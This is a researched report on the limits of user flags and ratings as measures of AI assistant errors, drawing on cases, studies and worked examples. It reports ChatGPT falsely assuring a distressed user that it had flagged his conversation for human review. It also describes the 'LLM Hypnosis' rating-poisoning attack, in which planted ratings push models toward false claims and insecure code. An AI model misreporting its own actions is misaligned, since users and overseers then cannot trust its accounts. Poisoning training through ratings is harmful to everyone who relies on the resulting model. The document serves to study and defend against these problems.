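A user can rate an answer within seconds, before anything shows whether it was right. Faulty code usually fails within minutes, and a traveller finds out that evening whether a restaurant exists. But a tenant who relies on the wrong notice period may not find out until they try to move, and an invented tax deduction could go unnoticed for a year. By then, the tenant may have given the answer a thumbs-up because it was clear and polite.

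Discovering the error late also makes the other two factors less likely. After three months the tenant may not remember whether the figure came from the assistant, a website or a friend, so they may not blame the model. Even if they do, to flag it they have to find the answer in an old conversation that may no longer exist. Complaining to the landlord, who can still change the outcome, will seem a better use of their time.

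Delays can also make a new model look better than it is. Suppose the old and new versions make the same number of errors per month, and users discover and flag them at a steady rate over the 90 days after each answer. One month of answers from the old version eventually drew 60 flags. At the end of the new version's first month, its answers are 15 days old on average, so users have filed only a sixth of the flags they eventually will. The developer sees 10 flags, compared with 60 for the old version, and may conclude that the problem is nearly solved.

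To avoid this mistake, the developer can file each flag under the date of the answer and, for both versions, count only flags that arrive within, say, seven days of that date. The comparison is then fair if users discover errors in both versions at the same speed. But this method misses most errors that users discover later, so the developer still has to look for those in another way.

### The Allan Brooks case

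In May 2025, Allan Brooks spent nearly a month in conversations with ChatGPT that convinced him he had to save the world. With Brooks's permission, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025). ChatGPT told Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet, urged him to warn the National Security Agency and other government bodies, and encouraged him to build a tractor beam.

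For most of that time, Brooks had no reason to flag anything because he believed the answers. When he realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally. Brooks asked whether this was true, and ChatGPT said it had triggered a moderation flag "manually". A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and ChatGPT claimed the conversation was now marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

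None of this was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot start a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. The false assurance was itself a confident error, and it was especially damaging to flag data because a user who believed it would have had no reason to report the problem again.

Brooks remained sceptical and wrote to OpenAI's support team. He received an automated screening message, then a reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and what it remembered. When he objected that he was reporting serious psychological harm, the next reply gave general information about hallucinations and suggested a thumbs-down for any response that was "incorrect or otherwise problematic". Brooks sent more details, including files of excerpts, and still got no sign that anyone had read them. A thumbs-down on a single answer would have been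 a poor way to report a delusion that had built up over a month.

Adler also mentions a distressed user who died in April 2025 and had believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives. Two extreme cases can't show how often this happens, but a developer could find out by searching for conversations in which the assistant claims to have filed a report, since every such claim is false if the product has no such function. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and testing whether it describes them honestly. Showing users the real form when they ask to report a conversation would also help.

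Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Unlike a user flag, an automatic flag does not depend on the user recognising the problem, so a monitoring system could have reported it weeks before Brooks did.

### Errors that outside tests find

Outside testers can find confident errors without waiting for a user to notice, because they know the right answers before they ask. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported on a study of answers that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude gave to voting questions before the American midterm elections. Nearly a third of the answers were incomplete or outdated.

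Flags would reveal few of these errors. Suppose 14% of a chatbot's answers about voting were wrong, and users rated 0.6% of the answers, as they did at Google's Cider Chat. Even if every rating were a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, users would flag only 6 of the 140 errors in 1,000 answers, or about 4%. The real share would be lower because some ratings would go to correct answers. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may not notice until it has passed, and one who wrongly concludes that they can't vote may never find out.

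The results of outside tests depend partly on what the testers count as an error. An answer that gives the right deadline but doesn't mention that identification is required could pass one test and fail another.

The choice of questions also affects the error rate that testers measure. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined 2,400 answers from six models to questions tailored to ten American states. ISD, the research institute that published the work, chose those states partly because their election rules had recently changed or might soon change. This is a sensible way to look for outdated answers, but it may produce a higher error rate than a typical voter encounters. Testers also can't anticipate every situation, and user flags can still draw attention to the ones they miss, such as that of a voter who moved between counties last week.

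### A comparison with drug side effects

Researchers have measured the underreporting of drug side effects for decades. Most countries ask doctors, and often patients, to report suspected side effects, but many never do. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of reports with a fuller count of side effects, for example from medical records. In the median study, 94% of side effects went unreported, a recall of 6%. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median unreported share was still 85%.

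The share of side effects that go unreported varies too much between studies for a regulator to estimate the true total by multiplying the number of reports by about 17. In the middle half of the studies, the share ranged from 82% to 98%, so 100 reports could stand for about 560 to 5,000 side effects, and a quarter of the studies lay beyond each end of that range. Regulators treat the reports mainly as a sign that something may be wrong, and use other data to find out how common it is. Developers would do well to treat flags the same way.

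These percentages should not be applied to chatbots, though. Most people who report side effects are health professionals, some with a legal duty to report, whereas chatbot users have neither the training nor the duty. A side effect also usually produces a symptom, even if the doctor blames something else, but a false date in an essay may have no visible effect. And a drug stays the same for years, which gives researchers time to measure underreporting, while a developer may replace a model within months. Recall for confident errors could well be below 6%, but the drug studies can't establish that.

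### Finding errors without relying on users to notice

Developers can catch more of the errors that users discover late by asking users again later. They should choose conversations at random, whether or not the user rated them, and set the delay by topic, perhaps a day for a recipe and a month for advice about a lease. A factual question such as "Did the notice period turn out to be correct?" is more useful than asking whether the user was satisfied, and users should be able to answer that they don't know yet.

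Such questions still won't reveal errors that the user never discovers, and many people won't reply. The developer also has to keep the conversation linked to the user for weeks, so it would be best to ask permission at the start. A system that separates feedback from user IDs for privacy, as Anthropic's does, would need another way to reach the user, such as a prompt the next time they open the same chat.

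Expert checks do not depend on the user. A tenancy lawyer can compare the answer with the lease and the law, and a pharmacist can look up the dose. Experts should look things up because a fluent answer may mislead them too. Their time is expensive, so it makes sense to spend much of it on topics where users can't easily check the answer and an error would do serious harm.

Automated fact checks can cover far more answers. A program splits an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unresolved. It can find errors in conversations that nobody rated if it is run on a random sample. Testing whether a cited link works is particularly easy, and it is worthwhile because users trusted broken links as much as valid ones. Checking whether the linked page supports the claim takes more work, and a working link to an outdated election page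 could lead the program to approve an outdated answer. The program also can't use a public web search to verify claims about a private lease.

Before relying on a checker, the developer should find out what it misses, for example by adding answers with known errors to the sample and counting how many it catches. If it finds 90 of 100 invented citations but only 40 of 100 wrong dates, its raw results will overstate invented citations relative to wrong dates, just as flags might. Planted errors can be easier to find than natural ones, so the added answers should include some with confirmed errors from real conversations.

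The developer can use the same collection to estimate how many users notice each kind of error. Volunteers would use the ordinary interface, and some of the answers they received would contain known errors. Researchers would then ask what the volunteers had noticed and whom they blamed, because a missing flag doesn't show which of the three steps failed. Before the volunteers left, the researchers would tell them which answers were false. People who know they are in a study will probably read more carefully than usual, and a larger share of them will notice errors than in everyday use.

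## Prank and hostile flags, and the evidence from schools

Some users flag answers they don't think are bad. They may be bored, angry about a rule, or hoping to change what the model tells other people. If they do it for fun or to cause trouble, the flag is a prank flag. It takes a second to send, but a reviewer needs several minutes to check it, and it looks the same as an honest complaint in the database.

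### Why people send hostile flags

| Motive | Example | Is the answer bad? |
|---|---|---|
| Play | A pupil presses every thumbs-down on the screen to amuse a friend | Usually not |
| Testing the limits | A user coaxes a chatbot into an insult, then reports it | Often |
| Protest | A user flags a correct refusal because they object to the rule behind it | Not under the developer's rules |
| Coordinated reporting | Members of a forum agree to flag every answer about a politician | Sometimes |
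| Trying to change the model | Someone rates false answers as good so that later versions will repeat them | The ratings are wrong on purpose |

Only the first of these is strictly a prank. A user who provokes an insult and reports it has found a real failure, even if few other people would see it. Some developers ask people to do this. In *Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System*, Levonian and Henkel (2024) asked 17 educators and system designers to provoke an AI maths tutor before pupils used it. The testers gave negative feedback on 39 messages that the safety filter should have caught, and the researchers used this feedback to set the filter's thresholds.

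Coordination doesn't make a complaint false either. The users who exposed the bias in Twitter's image-cropping tool also worked together. But a developer who treats a thousand coordinated flags as independent discoveries will overestimate how many people noticed the fault on their own.

People who want to change the model may never flag an answer, since giving a false answer a thumbs-up can work just as well. A developer who looks for abuse only among thumbs-down ratings would miss them.

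### An example from a school

Suppose 20 pupils each flag one bad answer from an AI tutor, and another 20 each flag 10 good answers as a prank. The developer receives 220 flags, of which 20 are right, so flag precision is 9%. If the developer counts each pupil once, 20 of 40 are right, and precision rises to 50%.

Counting pupils instead of flags doesn't identify the pranksters. It only stops a pupil who presses the button ten times from having ten times as much influence. It works well here because the honest pupils flagged one answer each. If four conscientious pupils had sent all 20 of the true flags, the result would be much worse:

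| | True | Prank | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flag | 20 | 200 | 9% |
| Each pupil once, 20 honest pupils | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| Each pupil once, 4 honest pupils | 4 | 20 | 17% |

In the last case, a developer who kept only one flag per pupil would also lose 16 of the 20 real complaints. It is safer to store every flag and weight each pupil's flags so that they add up to one in the totals.

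The same idea can save reviewers time. At three minutes each, 220 flags take 11 hours to check. Checking one flag per pupil takes two hours, and reviewers can then read the remaining flags from any pupil whose first flag was right.

### What the evidence from schools measures

There seems to be no published dataset of pupils' prank flags on AI answers, so nobody outside the companies can say whether the numbers in this example are realistic. The available evidence concerns related behaviour:

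| Evidence | What the figures count | How it differs from a prank flag |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp maths tutor, 2024 | Pupils' messages that software marked as inappropriate | No pupil pressed a flag button |
| Khanmigo and MagicSchool | Alerts about pupils' messages | No pupil pressed a flag button |
| DingTalk and Google Classroom, 2020 | Star ratings of a whole app | The ratings were public, and many were meant to stop lessons |
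| Colorado's school tip line | Reports about people's safety | A report takes more effort and may bring in the police |

Students in Sierra Leone, Liberia, Ghana and Rwanda use the maths tutor Rori on WhatsApp. Levonian and Henkel studied a short conversation in which GPT-3.5 encouraged students to believe that practice would improve their maths. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students held 8,755 of these conversations. Software flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000 of the students' messages, mostly for harassment or sexual content. The researchers judged that all the flagged messages deserved some correction, and they found nothing objectionable in the messages GPT-3.5 wrote.

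Those figures probably understate what pupils would do in an open-ended chat, because the tutor led the conversation and ended it after about ten turns. In an earlier classroom trial with 109 students, the software flagged nothing. At the rate seen later, a trial of that size would have produced only one or two flagged messages, so the lack of flags is weak evidence that pupils behave better with a teacher in the room.

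Students in the classroom trial were also asked to rate each conversation from one to five stars, which is closer to a user flag. Sixteen conversations got fewer than five stars. Levonian and Henkel read them and found no clear difference from the five-star conversations. Some of these students may have been playing with the stars, but they could also have been bored or disliked the topic. Even a reviewer with the whole transcript can't reliably tell which explanation is right.

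Products for schools also flag messages automatically, and a joke can trigger a flag. According to Khan Academy's *Why was my conversation with Khanmigo flagged?*, its AI tutor flags threats and references to harm "even if meant as a joke". Khan Academy admits that the system sometimes flags acceptable messages. MagicSchool's *Student Moderations* describes alerts for gibberish, button-mashing, off-topic use and attempts to override the AI's instructions. MagicSchool says its system ignores common exaggerations such as "this homework is killing me" and checks the whole conversation before raising an alert.

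Teachers have good reason to want these alerts, since a threat that looks like a joke may be serious. But if the school counts the alerts together with thumbs-down ratings, a class that types nonsense for an afternoon will make the AI tutor look worse.

### The one-star campaigns of 2020

The clearest evidence that pupils will coordinate to misuse a rating button comes from the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when Chinese schools moved lessons to DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace app. More than 50 million students used its live video on the first day back, according to TechNode's *DingTalk begs for stars on China's app stores* (2020). A rumour spread that app stores would remove an app whose rating fell low enough, and students organised a campaign to lower DingTalk's rating. On 11 February, the app received over 15,000 one-star reviews and just over 2,000 five-star ones.

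Even if a different pupil wrote each of those one-star reviews, the reviewers were only about 3 in 10,000 of the students using the app. Yet their reviews made up nearly nine-tenths of that day's one-star and five-star reviews. When few users respond, a small campaign can easily outnumber everyone else who does.

Li and Horwitz (2020) reported in *Alibaba's DingTalk gets bad grades from China's stuck-at-home students* that DingTalk responded by begging pupils to stop venting their anger on the app. The company also posted a cartoon apology with a catchy song, which drew nearly 17 million views. On 17 February, a wave of five-star reviews arrived, some apparently from older users who wanted to scold the students. By 27 February, the rating had recovered to 2.6 stars. The later reviews were no better as evidence about the app, since many were a reaction to the campaign.

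News outlets disagree about how far the rating fell. The Independent's *Coronavirus* reports a drop from 4.9 stars to 1.4, whereas TechNode says the rating was already poor before the school features arrived. The outlets may have looked at different stores or dates.

Pupils elsewhere copied the idea. Google Classroom's rating fell from 4.3 stars to 2 on Google's app store, and one reviewer wrote, "If you rate this one star we won't have online school". Apple told The Independent that negative reviews alone would not get an app removed. In *Student-led movement to ban Google Classroom*, the Buffalo, New York, television station WKBW reported that the app's rating on Apple's store also fell, from 3.7 stars to 1.7, in the two weeks after a TikTok video called for bad reviews.

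Many of these ratings were a protest against schoolwork, but some reviewers also reported problems with the apps. Some Google Classroom reviewers reported glitches, and DingTalk users complained that lessons stuttered. Many DingTalk reviews blamed the app for spoiling an extended holiday, according to Shine's *Students pan DingTalk with one-star reviews*. That complaint was sincere, but no engineer could fix it. If DingTalk had discarded every one-star review from those weeks, it would also have lost the reports about the video.

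These campaigns offer only limited guidance on AI assistants. Pupils could watch an app's public store rating fall and try to push it lower, whereas a thumbs-down in a private chat doesn't visibly change a public score. Pupils also thought they could end their online lessons. A class that believed enough flags would make the school drop its AI tutor might well try the same thing.

### False reports to a school tip line

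Safe2Tell lets people in Colorado anonymously report threats, bullying and other worries about pupils. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Year* (2026) counts 31,177 reports and classes 2.2% of them as false, meaning that the sender had malicious intent. Another 1.2% were harmless misuse, such as a complaint that a coach trained students too hard, and the remaining 96.6% were "valid".

That percentage doesn't measure flag precision, because Safe2Tell counts a report as valid if the sender meant well, even when investigators find nothing or have too little information to act. Local teams marked 620 of the 2,568 reports about school staff, about 24%, as unfounded. The share of honest reports can therefore be far higher than the share of correct ones, and the same is surely true of flags on AI answers.

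Judging intent is also difficult. One of the programme's examples of a false report is a claim that a student had broken another's arm in an assault. A staff member who saw the incident said the injured student had fallen, but a pupil watching from a distance could have believed it was an assault.

The share of Safe2Tell reports that were false fell from 3.7% in 2023–24 (Colorado Attorney General, *Safe2Tell annual report confirms historic year in reporting*) to 1.8% of 29,302 reports in 2025–26 (The Pagosa Springs Sun, *Safe2Tell sets record*, 2026). Elsewhere, a few studies found either that false reports were rare or that they became less frequent once students saw staff following up on tips properly, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Tip Lines Can Lower Violence Exposure in Schools*. Still, a summary from the US Office of Justice Programs lists identifying bogus tips among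 the most common challenges of running a tip line. Even a few false reports can create a lot of work if staff have to take every one seriously.

Pranks may make up more than 2% of flags on an AI tutor. A tip line asks for details and sends them to school staff and the police, which probably deters many jokers. Pupils can give a thumbs-down without explaining why, and they are accusing a machine rather than a person.

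### What happened with BlenderBot 3

The best public data on hostile chatbot users come from the adults who tried Meta's BlenderBot 3. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that accompanied the launch, argued that a model learning from the public would need training methods that could withstand adversarial behaviour. Xu and colleagues later estimated that about 30% of participants held adversarial conversations or sent toxic messages.

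It would be natural to ignore the feedback from those conversations, but the results suggest otherwise. Paid reviewers judged samples of the bot's messages, three reviewers to a message, and found these shares to be bad:

| User's rating | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 61% | 64% |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 56% | 50% |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 46% | 52% |
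| Thumbs-down, other | 29% | 34% |
| Thumbs-up | 8% | 19% |
| No rating | 15% | 23% |

In three of the four categories, thumbs-down from adversarial conversations were slightly more likely to be right than those from other conversations. This is partly because the bot made more mistakes in adversarial conversations, so even careless flags would land on a bad message more often. But messages that got a thumbs-down there were still much more likely to be bad than the average message in those conversations. A user can insult a chatbot and still honestly report that its reply made no sense, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback was probably genuine.

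The thumbs-up look more suspicious. In adversarial conversations, the reviewers rejected 19% of the messages users had liked, more than twice the share in ordinary ones. Some users may have liked a rude reply because they found it funny. Again, part of the gap reflects the larger number of bad messages in adversarial conversations.

The overall precision of the thumbs-down, weighted by category size, is about 51%. The other 49% weren't necessarily pranks, since the paid reviewers had no stake in the conversation and may have accepted replies that didn't answer the user's question. Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to how hard it is to judge conversation.

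They also tried removing unreliable users. They trained a classifier on users' ratings to predict whether a message was good, then dropped the ratings of people who disagreed with its predictions too often. This raised the classifier's accuracy only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid reviewers instead of 94,428 ratings from users gave 88.8% accuracy, and using both gave 89.2%. The comparison favours the paid labels, because similar reviewers also supplied the correct answers for the test. Even so, hostile users were apparently not the main weakness in the data.

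The project did improve the chatbot. BlenderBot 3x gave good responses 94.4% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the original. In tests on a smaller version, training directly on users' ratings made little difference. Training a classifier on those ratings, which could then label all of the bot's messages, helped much more, perhaps partly because the classifier averaged out individual users' odd choices.

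### Judging users or single labels

Researchers can't easily measure how well a filter catches trolls in real data, because nobody knows for certain who the trolls are. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, therefore created simulated ones. Their benchmark, SafetyMix, starts with messages that paid workers had labelled safe or unsafe, and assigns them to simulated users with about ten messages each. Half of the users are helpers who always label correctly. The other half are trolls of one type:

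- An ordinary troll gives the wrong label 80% of the time.
- A master troll does the same with messages that are difficult to classify.
- A safe troll marks everything as safe.
- An unsafe troll marks everything as unsafe.
- A lazy troll often labels at random.
- A gaslight troll sends only difficult unsafe messages and marks them all as safe.

A classifier then learns from the mixture. To find suspicious labels, Ju and colleagues divided the data into parts, trained a model on all but one part, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the part it had not seen. They repeated this for each part. One method removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another first removed all labels from users with too many disagreements, then removed the remaining suspicious labels one by one. The table gives the final classifier's error rate on clean test data:

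| Users in the mixture | No filter | Single labels | Whole users only | Users, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpers only | 4% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| With ordinary trolls | 31% | 19% | 23% | 12% |
| With master trolls | 29% | 18% | 23% | 11% |
| With safe trolls | 21% | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| With unsafe trolls | 22% | 21% | 21% | 10% |
| With lazy trolls | 16% | 8% | 13% | 8% |
| With gaslight trolls | 21% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

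A user's other labels help because one strange label could be an honest mistake, but eight out of ten suggest a habit. Removing whole users was still often worse than checking single labels, because an ordinary troll labels a fifth of messages correctly and removing the troll discards those labels too. The best results came from checking each label and also considering the user's other labels.

Ju and colleagues also tested a gentler method that scores each label by combining the two:

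score = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of that probability over the same user's other labels, and α sets how much weight the single label gets. Suppose α is 0.5 and the model gives a label a probability of 0.6. The score is 0.75 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.4 if they average 0.2. With a cut-off at 0.5, the developer would keep the label from the first user and discard the same label from the second. This method had an error rate of 15% with ordinary trolls, and it did no measurable harm when every user was a helper.

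None of these filters worked against gaslight trolls, and the classifier performed worse with the filters than without them. This is probably because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult messages. The model therefore had little chance of learning that the trolls were wrong, and could mistake honest labels for errors.

The filters also discarded a lot of good data. Of the labels that the best method removed, only 54% were ones it was supposed to catch with ordinary trolls, and 40% with safe trolls. The helpers in SafetyMix never make mistakes or disagree with one another, so the loss among real users could be greater. Most products are also likely to face far fewer trolls than the 50% in this mixture.

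In a check on real BlenderBot 3 conversations, it again worked better to consider a user's other messages than to judge each message alone. But that check used only 527 messages, and its aim was to detect bad messages from users, not dishonest ratings.

### Planted ratings that change a model

More recently, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested what a determined user could achieve with ratings. The attacker could write prompts and rate the answers, like any other user, but could not edit the answers or the training data. The researchers mixed the attacker's planted ratings with ordinary ones and trained small open models on the result. The main tests used Zephyr-7B, which is far smaller than today's leading assistants.

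| Test | Planted ratings | Ordinary ratings | Bad answers before | Bad answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, false financial news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |
| Multiple choice, fictional entities | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Open-ended, insecure code | 200 | 1,800 | Not given | 60% |
| Open-ended, false claims | 5,000 | 5,000 | Not given | 16% |

The first row is the most worrying, because only about 1% of the ratings were planted. Hillel and colleagues found that success depended mainly on the number of planted ratings rather than their share. They suggest that the planted ratings all pushed the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones concerned other matters and did little to counteract them. If that also holds for large commercial models, a developer can't count on millions of honest users to outweigh a few dozen hostile ones.

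The open-ended results are more reassuring. When asked a question without two answers to choose from, as is usual with an assistant, the model mostly kept to the facts it had already learned. It took 5,000 planted ratings, half of the training data, to get false claims into 16% of its answers. Insecure code was an exception. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already produce than to teach it a new fact. Insecure code often runs normally, so ordinary users would be unlikely to flag it.

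The attack looks much weaker with another widely used training method, where its figures were about 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues, however, call this comparable to their main results. They note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. In most of the tests, scores on a general knowledge benchmark barely changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed the attack.

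### Defences and the honest users they ignore

Every defence uses patterns in the data to estimate which flags are hostile. Honest users sometimes produce the same patterns, especially if they flag often or belong to a small group.

The simplest defence is to limit how many of each user's ratings count. If the limit is five per account on each topic, someone needs 20 accounts to plant 100 ratings, which would hinder a bored pupil more than an organised group. The limit also discards valid reports from people with a lot to report, such as a blind user who finds ten real faults in the way an assistant describes images. Pupils who share a classroom tablet may also count as one user. A developer that removes user IDs from feedback to protect privacy would have to apply the limit first.

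**Reliability weights** give more influence to users whose earlier flags were right. One simple formula is:

weight = (confirmed flags + 1) ÷ (checked flags + 2)

The added numbers give a new user a weight of one half and stop a single checked flag from fully determining a user's weight. In the school example, suppose reviewers check the one flag from each honest pupil and two from each prankster. An honest pupil then gets a weight of 2/3 and a prankster 1/4. If every flag counts separately, the pranksters' 200 flags still outweigh the 20 true ones, and weighted precision is only 21%. If the same weights apply but each pupil counts only once, it rises to 73%.

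These weights depend on the reviewers being right. Suppose a pupil flags five answers that use a demeaning term for her community, and the reviewers, who don't know the term, reject all five. Her weight falls to 1/7. If the developer uses the weights to decide which flags to read, her next complaint will probably go unread, and nobody will discover the mistake. A better system would base weights only on flags for checkable errors, such as a wrong date, and have people from different backgrounds recheck some rejected flags. Most users also send too few flags for the developer to learn much about how reliable they are.

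**Agreement between users** filters out scattered pranks, because two jokers are unlikely to pick the same fault by chance. In private chats, users rarely see the same answer, so the developer has to look for similar complaints about similar answers. The drawback is that real faults often get only one flag. Suppose 100 people each encounter a fault, and each has a 1% chance of flagging it:

| Flags required | Chance that the fault qualifies |
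|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% |
| At least 2 | 26% |
| At least 3 | 8% |

Requiring agreement between users' flags works best against pupils acting alone and worst against coordinated campaigns, which pass easily because their members have agreed in advance on what to flag. A fault that affects only speakers of a small language might never get enough matching flags to qualify.

**Time clustering** looks for sudden bursts, which are typical of campaigns. In March 2020, the video app Zoom's rating climbed from 2.4 stars to 3.6 within a day as thousands of one-star ratings disappeared from Google's store, according to Android Police's *Zoom's Android app rating has been absolutely destroyed by coronavirus* (2020). The outlet suspected a campaign by students or bots, but couldn't establish whether Google's staff or an automatic system had removed the ratings. Tolomei (2020), in *Google Play updates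 and information*, soon confirmed that some apps were getting a spike in inappropriate one-star reviews and that Google had expanded its ability to remove them. Developers could report reviews unrelated to the experience of using the app. That test is sensible, but it can't be applied to a bare thumbs-down, which has no text to read.

Real problems also cause bursts, as they did with Claude in August 2025. In September 2024, Safe2Tell received 198 reports of planned school attacks, compared with 17 to 31 in each month from October to May. It also received 1,423 duplicate reports that September, more than a third of the year's total. Safe2Tell regards duplicates as a sign of a healthy reporting culture, but an automatic filter might have treated them as an attack on the reporting system.

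A developer should therefore set a burst of flags aside rather than delete it, keeping it out of the totals and training while reviewers read a random sample. If 45 of 50 sampled flags are pranks, the developer can discount the burst and still investigate the other five.

Someone should read every urgent report, regardless of these defences. A pupil who has sent ten prank flags may be telling the truth when he reports that the tutor encouraged a friend to hurt herself. Ignoring that report could do great harm, even if giving his flags little weight in a monthly chart does not.

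Unlike most developers, teachers can also discuss flags with the people who submit them. The tip-line studies suggest that false reports may become less common when students see staff handle reports properly. A teacher could tell the class which of last week's flags led to a correction, and ask a student who flagged forty answers in a minute what was wrong with the answers.

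## Retraining a moderation filter on flags

A moderation filter is a classifier that blocks or marks messages that appear to break the rules. Developers have to retrain filters as slang, news and rules change, and they can use user flags as a free source of new examples. But users also flag messages they merely dislike, so a filter trained on flags can treat some groups unfairly even if every flag is sincere. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where people flag each other's posts, but the filters around AI assistants learn from labelled examples in much the same way.

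### Labels or requests for review

A developer can use flags directly as labels, counting every flagged message as a violation and every other message as harmless. This takes almost no work, but it treats dislike as proof of a violation and silence as approval. *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring Telegram, considers a milder version that counts a post as correctly classified if a user saw or clicked on it and didn't mark it.

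The safer choice is to have a trained reviewer read each flagged message and to train on the reviewer's verdict. A false flag then becomes a correctly labelled harmless example, which is especially useful. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), filters often block too much because their training data contain too few harmless prompts worded like harmful ones.

Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, combines the two approaches. According to *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the company sends human annotators the day's most reported videos, each with more than 30 reports, along with videos that attracted many dislikes or negative comments. Its examples of good videos are ones that staff have already reviewed and no user has reported. If users report a video that breaks no rule, the training data can include an explanation of why it upsets people but is still allowed.

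After launch, Kuaishou retrains the filter daily on a few hundred videos. Reviewers see a video only if the filter's decision conflicts with users' reactions, so they never see mistakes that the filter and the users share. For example, they would not see a harmless video that many users report and the filter also rejects.

Lu and colleagues treat a lower report rate as the sign of a better filter, and in trials on two parts of the platform, reports fell by 24% and 19%. But a filter could also reduce reports by removing harmless videos that viewers dislike. Their filter classified 92.4% of 1,000 test videos correctly, but the researchers had kept only videos on which the annotators agreed, so the test left out the hardest cases.

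### Equal violations, unequal flags

Suppose two groups of users break the rules equally often, but other people flag group B's harmless messages four times as often as group A's:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Flags on violations (20% in both) | 400 | 400 |
| Flags on harmless messages (0.2% and 0.8%) | 196 | 784 |
| All flags | 596 | 1,184 |
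| Violation rate that the flags suggest | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Flag precision | 67% | 34% |

If the developer uses the flags as labels, group B seems to break the rules twice as often as group A. Both rates are also below the true rate of 2%, and the training data label 1,600 violations from each group as harmless.

The classifier in *Some people aren't worth listening to* (2020) learns to ignore unreliable users, but that probably wouldn't help much here. If many people dislike how group B writes, their flags will agree, and the classifier may learn to match them.

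Reviewing every flag removes the false ones and leaves 400 confirmed violations in each group, but the counts match only because users flagged the same share of violations in both. Suppose group B writes in a language that few other users can read, and users flag only 5% of its violations. Reviewers would then confirm 100 violations in group B and 400 in group A. If group B's violations are mostly abuse of its own members, the people who most need the filter would supply the fewest examples for training it. More careful reviewing can't fix this, because reviewers never see the unflagged messages.

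Training only on reviewed messages creates a different problem. In the original example, 67% of group A's reviewed messages are violations, compared with 34% of group B's. A filter that can tell the groups apart by dialect could learn that group B's messages are safer, which is also wrong. The same flags can therefore bias a filter in either direction, depending on how the developer builds the training data.

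### The feedback loop

A filter also affects which messages users can flag later. Suppose 5,000 of group B's harmless messages contain slang that outsiders find rude, and these messages receive about 600 of the 784 false flags. Users then flag 12% of the slang messages, 20% of violations and 0.2% of everything else. Suppose also that a filter trained with these flags as labels learns the rates perfectly and blocks any kind of message that users flag more than 10% of the time.

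In the first round, the filter blocks all 2,000 violations in each group, but also 5,000 harmless messages from group B.

In the second round, users can't see the blocked messages to flag them, so flags on group B's messages fall from 1,184 to about 186. This looks like a great success. If the developer adds the blocked messages to the training data as violations, the share of slang messages labeled as violations rises from 12% to 100%.

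By the third round, the filter gives higher scores to messages that only resemble the slang, such as by using the same grammar, and blocks some of those too. Some members of group B may leave or change how they write, so the next training set contains even fewer harmless examples of their speech.

Reviewing the flags in the first round would have prevented this, provided the reviewers knew the slang was harmless. Starting the review in the second round would be too late, since the blocked messages no longer receive flags.

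Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of a bank, which never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid a loan. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) reports a simulation of several rounds of lending in which one group made up 15% of applicants. The initial data for one of the models contained nobody from that group who had repaid. This model rejected the whole group in every round, so it never collected the data that would have corrected it.

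The bank's own records hid the problem. The researchers measured how often each model ranked a borrower who would repay above one who would not:

| Initial data | On the data the bank collected | On an unbiased sample |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 79.5% | 75.6% |
| Missing the group's good borrowers | 81.1% | 66.0% |

The worse model looked slightly better to the bank. A bank has to risk money to learn whether a rejected applicant would repay, but developers of moderation filters can have a reviewer read a blocked message without delivering it to anyone.

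### Bias among flaggers and reviewers

People do flag harmless messages unequally. In *Ingroup bias is prevalent in user reports of hate and abuse online* (Enock, Margetts and Bright, 2025), Americans read invented comments below a news story and flagged those they would normally report. Half of the comments were abusive and half were mildly critical. In four of the five experiments, each person saw comments about only one side of a dispute:

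| Dispute | Abuse of own side | Abuse of other side | Criticism of own side | Criticism of other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political party | 50.5% | 43.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Vaccination | 55.3% | 49.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Climate change | 56.5% | 48.6% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| Abortion | 65.4% | 53.7% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

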